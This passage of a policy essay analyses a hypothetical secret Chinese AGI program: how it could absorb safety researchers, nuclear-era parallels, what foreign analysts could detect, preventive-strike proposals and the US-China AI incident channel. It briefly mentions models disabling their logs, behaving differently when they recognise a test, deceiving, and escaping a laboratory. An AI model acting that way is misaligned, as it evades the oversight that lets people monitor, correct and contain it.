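The tester would be in a worse position than Li, because her workplace would be secret. If she told a journalist or a foreign colleague, she could go to prison. Her best protection would be a powerful patron who already agreed with her.

### The weapons scientists as a precedent

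China's weapons scientists had the kind of access that AI safety researchers might hope for. Qian Xuesen could speak to Zhou Enlai directly, and the warhead designers' objections led to the live missile test of 1966, which was more dangerous than the original plan. In 1986 the bomb designers Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min used their access to urge faster nuclear testing before an international ban could stop it. In their best-known advice, these scientists sought to make the weapons work and never asked the leadership to give them up.

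Scientists with access to leaders could also mislead them. In June 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, Qian published a calculation suggesting that sunlight could support grain yields many times higher than farmers were getting. He was an expert on rockets, but his prestige lent support to a disastrous campaign. A famous AI scientist who wrongly told leaders that alignment was nearly solved could do similar harm.

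The scientists had almost no public independence. Wang Ganchang, one of the leading physicists, worked under a false name for 17 years. Access to leaders didn't guarantee safety either. After a mob beat the missile materials expert Yao Tongbin to death in June 1968, Zhou ordered a list of specialists to protect. Zhao Jiuzhang, whose letter to Zhou had revived the satellite program, killed himself that October after months of persecution.

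American scientists did not have much more influence over their own bomb. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition against using it on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but President Truman apparently never saw it. After the war, though, they could campaign in public, and many did.

The AI researchers are in a different position because people such as Yao and Zeng have already said publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Leaders who recruited them would know their views, and presenting them later as unconcerned would be awkward, though far from impossible.

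### More authority, or absorption

A national program could give safety researchers access and computing power they badly need. Concordia mostly has to test models from the outside, often after release. Inside a program, its staff could examine a model during training, compare versions, and use enough chips to run serious experiments. The state could also order every participating company to cooperate, whereas voluntary pledges can't compel them to.

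Recent events offer some support for this hope, as Chinese safety researchers' ideas have reached official documents, sometimes within a year or two. Zhou Bowen already chairs a national standards group. According to China Daily, when the second framework appeared, the regulator's website published a commentary by Wang Yingchun of Zhou's laboratory that described the framework's aim as keeping AI under human control. The third version describes deceptive models in terms alignment researchers would recognize. Singer and colleagues also saw signs in a 2025 speech by Xi that the CnAISDA group was influencing the leadership.

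The evidence that a crash program would absorb safety researchers is stronger, because it concerns how institutions act under a deadline. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy already train models, and Zeng's institute helped create the AGI platform in Wuhan. A director under pressure could move staff from safety to capability work without hiring anyone or renaming the lab. The bomb program reassigned scientists in much the same way.

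Safety work also uses many of the same skills as work on making models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and more useful in nearly every way. People who test whether a model can hack also know a good deal about how to make it hack better, and that knowledge would interest the military. Lee finds little sign in the army's public doctrine that anyone there favors restraint.

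A crash program would probably weaken Chinese safety researchers' foreign contacts first. These researchers gained much of their standing at home through international work, including the 2023 summit in Britain and joint statements with Western scientists. Those who joined a classified program could no longer share results or travel freely. Others could keep attending conferences but would know much less about the most dangerous models.

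Arguing for a slowdown could also become politically risky. When the head of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and state media described it as a Cold War tactic. A Chinese scientist who made the same proposal during a declared race would seem to be repeating the enemy's argument.

A few senior figures and testers would most likely get better access and more compute, and leaders would listen to them about safeguards that didn't threaten the schedule. Most safety researchers at the large state laboratories would probably spend more of their time making the system work. Safety researchers' influence over a decision to stop would depend on whether Xi or Ding already had doubts, since no Chinese safety body has yet publicly halted a major training run against the developer's wishes. Zhipu's delay and Moonshot's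 cuts were the companies' own decisions.

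## What could outsiders learn about a secret Chinese program?

Foreign governments could probably tell that China was building something very large, but they would have trouble learning how close the project was to AGI or how carefully its engineers were testing the system. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese AI comes from companies and researchers who choose to publish, and a crash program would silence many of them. The remaining evidence would mostly be things that are hard to hide, such as buildings and power lines.

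### What outsiders can see now

| Source | What it reveals | What it leaves out | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and visits | What researchers believe and who works with whom | Anything they have promised to keep quiet | Participants would stop talking almost at once |
| Papers | Training methods and often the compute used | Most failed attempts | New papers from participants would stop within months |
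| Open-weight models | Abilities, size and design | Training data and unreleased models | The strongest models would stop appearing |
| Job advertisements | Skills in demand and where the work is | The purpose of the work | They would become vague |
| Company filings | Revenue, losses and spending on research | State laboratories and private companies | As long as the companies stay listed |
| Satellite images and trade data | Construction, power capacity and some chip imports | What the computers are doing | Indefinitely |

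Outsiders can learn most when they have both a model and the paper describing it. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, can see that it uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so V3 took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage, which implies about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. That is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed, which is normal for efficient training.

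An outsider can check whether DeepSeek's account of its final training run is plausible, but can't tell how many experiments came before it. If DeepSeek had published the model without an accompanying report, outsiders would know the number of parameters but not the number of tokens, and their estimate of the total computation used in training could easily be several times too high or too low.

Company accounts might reveal a sudden jump in state funding or in spending on compute. Zhipu and MiniMax must now publish theirs because they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek is private and doesn't have to.

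Conversations would probably stop first, because an order is enough to end them. They are also the main source of evidence on whether Chinese researchers and officials believe in AGI, which matters a great deal for predicting whether China would start a matching program.

Outsiders could also learn from a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If DeepSeek's leading researchers stopped publishing within a few months of each other and its next model never appeared, foreign analysts would draw a similar conclusion. But they might be wrong, since a company can also close its models to make money.

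### Steps toward closure

China was already becoming harder to study before AGI was a political issue. In 2023 its main academic database, CNKI, suspended many foreign universities' access to some collections, including dissertations and conference papers. Since 2021 China has probably had at least two exascale supercomputers (machines that do a billion billion calculations per second), but their operators never entered them in the international Top500 ranking. Foreigners learned about them partly because the scientists who used them kept publishing.

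In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travelers might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. Anyone who went anyway was supposed to tell officials beforehand and brief them afterward. The next month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. These measures fell well short of a general ban, and Chinese researchers have continued to meet foreign colleagues.

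On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models on computers overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

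The exemptions are real concessions to openness, but the one for material that is already public does not cover an unpublished model. The simpler process still requires a license, so officials could learn about a powerful model before foreigners did and refuse permission. The controls are therefore weak evidence of a secret program today, but they would give Beijing a way to close off a program later without announcing a new policy.

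### What American analysts saw before China's 1964 test

The United States watched China's bomb program mostly from above, using Corona satellites and U-2 spy planes flown by pilots from Taiwan. By August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower about 325 feet high at Lop Nur, with part of a huge circle marked on the ground around it. In a special estimate issued on August 26 and since declassified, the intelligence agencies said they were now convinced that Lop Nur was a nuclear test site and that it could be ready in about two months.

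They were right about the site, but they also concluded that China would probably not test a bomb before 1965, because it would not have enough nuclear material, and China tested one 51 days later.

The mistake came from misjudging two plants. Analysts thought a plant at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, was China's plutonium reactor, and they calculated when it could produce enough for a bomb. Baotou actually made nuclear fuel and other materials, while the plutonium reactor was in Gansu and had not started running. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced its first weapons-grade uranium that January. Analysts knew about the plant but thought it was years from doing so, because its main building looked too small to make weapons-grade uranium without further construction.

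Analysts had good reason to expect China to use plutonium in its first test, because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all done so. An estimate from December 1960, when the agencies knew much less, had been closer. It gave 1963 as the most probable year for a first test and 1964 as possible. Later photographs allowed a more detailed calculation, but analysts based it on the wrong plant.

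After the explosion, American aircraft collected radioactive dust that had drifted out of China. Within days, laboratories found that the bomb had used uranium. This finding corrected years of mistaken analysis, but by then China already had the bomb.

### What satellites would show about an AGI program

Construction for an AGI program would be at least as visible as the tower at Lop Nur. Epoch AI started its estimate for Huawei's data center at Horinger by looking at the cooling units in satellite images. Analysts could do the same for a secret site, trace new power lines to it, and use estimates of Huawei's chip and memory production to work out the maximum number of chips it could hold. China might hide some of this by spreading the chips among ordinary data centers or by building underground, as Tencent has already done with a data center in mountain tunnels in Guizhou. But hidden sites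 would still have to release their heat, and a program that took half of China's compute would cause shortages that other companies would notice.

It would be much harder to tell what the chips were doing. The same building could serve chatbots to factories or train an AGI, and its roof would look the same in satellite photos either way. Heat images might help, because demand for chatbots varies with the time of day, while a long training run continues overnight. But a careful operator could obscure the difference by running other jobs.

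Differences in algorithms would add to the uncertainty about chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, a factor of about four. If its engineers also had unpublished methods that made their training one to three times as efficient as outsiders assumed, a rival using ordinary methods would need between 36,000 and 423,000 H100s to match the site, a factor of nearly 12. An analyst who assumed that China must follow the American path could repeat the plutonium mistake, most obviously if China reached AGI through robots or brain-inspired systems that used less compute.

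There may be no equivalent of the radioactive dust either. Outsiders could question a released model or study a cyberattack it had carried out, but a model that stayed inside one laboratory might leave them nothing to sample.

Safety practices would be the hardest part of a secret program to observe. Photographs can't show whether a tester can stop a training run or whether a model has been disabling its logs. Outsiders already know little about these practices, since companies such as DeepSeek test for dangerous abilities without publishing the results. Defectors and intercepted messages might reveal more, but a foreign government would have to decide whether to believe them, and it could rarely publish what it had learned.

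### How a rival might react to missing information

Missing information can cause mistakes in either direction. The United States underestimated China in August 1964 and overestimated the Soviet Union during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In an AGI race, though, officials would probably plan for the worst, because they would expect more blame for losing than for hurrying.

In an invented example, American officials believe they lead China by 10 to 14 months, and they will spend on safety only the part of that lead they feel sure of. Ten months is enough for a nine-month testing program. Then China closes its laboratories to outsiders. The officials' best guess is still 12 months, but the range widens to between 2 and 22. They now feel sure of only two months, so they cut testing from nine months to two, even though China's progress has not changed.

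*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) offers a serious counterargument. It presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, disaster becomes more likely when teams have more information about their rivals' abilities. Teams that know they are almost level also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Without any information about their rivals, they couldn't tell whether the risk would gain them anything.

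Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger depends on what the information would show. If China were far behind, openness would calm Washington and secrecy would be dangerous. If the two countries were nearly level, openness about capabilities could make both of them reckless. Information about safety practices is what outsiders are least likely to get, but sharing it looks more reliably useful, because a government that knew its rival was testing carefully would feel less pressure to skip its own tests.

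### Stokes's argument for planning to intervene

A rival that could not see into a Chinese program might consider stopping it. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that US officials run an exercise to work out when and how Washington might try to prevent a Chinese AGI. Stokes, a former White House official, also wants Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets there first. The options he considers include military strikes on Chinese data centers, possibly before China has AGI.

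Stokes describes Chinese policy as a messy mix in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but may never be as important as it is in Silicon Valley, and he does not assume that China is racing. He also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into useful and affordable capabilities. His recommendations include AI talks with China and a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

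Such an exercise has some merit even for people who would never approve a strike, because it would force officials to say in advance what evidence they would need, and they might find they could not get it. Stokes himself warns that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable. If so, a president could be asked to attack because of a milestone nobody could confirm.

The obvious danger of a strike is nuclear war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, considers it extremely reckless to attack data centers over how China might use them in the future. A strike could also fail. A model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive, so destroying the building where engineers trained it would not necessarily destroy the model. A strike would also give China a strong reason to hide its next project better.

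American officials faced a version of this choice in the 1960s. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson show from declassified papers that President Kennedy seriously considered preventive action against China's nuclear program. In July 1963 his envoy raised the subject with Khrushchev, who wasn't interested. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, thought a small Chinese arsenal would change less than people feared. He also doubted that Washington knew where all the important plants were, and an attack on the suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou would in fact have hit a fuel plant. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

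Other analysts think the threat of sabotage could deter governments from racing to superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines a claim by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks or even physical strikes to stop rivals that try. But this deterrence works only if each side can see when the other has gone too far, and a secret program would make that difficult. Secrecy could also encourage attacks on innocent projects.

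Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making America's AI industry resilient enough to withstand a conflict. They see danger in the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their approach is better suited to poor information than Stokes's, because the United States can strengthen its own data centers without knowing exactly what is happening in China's.

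### The dialogue and incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November.

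The agreement has little substance. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the US fact sheet does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the talks must not drift toward global governance.

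Chinese negotiators seemed to want more detail. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described their plans for the November AI talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which model behavior amounts to serious loss of control. They would also try to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

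There is no public sign that the United States and China settled any of this. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

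Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions.

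As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November round. Officials may have postponed it, or they may have held it quietly within other talks, as they did in September. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Even a modest dialogue could reveal useful information. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents already public. Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on building secure test environments and evaluating models that behave differently when they recognize a test (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Former US officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) think the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese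 officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

The incident channel would be least reliable for a secret program. If a model escaped from an undeclared laboratory, warning Washington would reveal that the laboratory existed. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986 and said nothing publicly for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. An escaped AI might not set off any alarm, or it might leave traces that looked like ordinary hacking. A government can also refuse to answer, as China's did in February 2023, when its defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

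Outsiders cannot use the dialogue or the channel to verify that a country has no secret program, has reported every serious incident or has followed its own safety rules. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends research on chips with built-in controls that could help enforce an agreement. Such chips might eventually show how much computing a declared data center was doing. But China would have to put the controls in Huawei's chips and let foreigners check them, and it is unlikely to agree while it suspects that Washington would use the results to choose targets.
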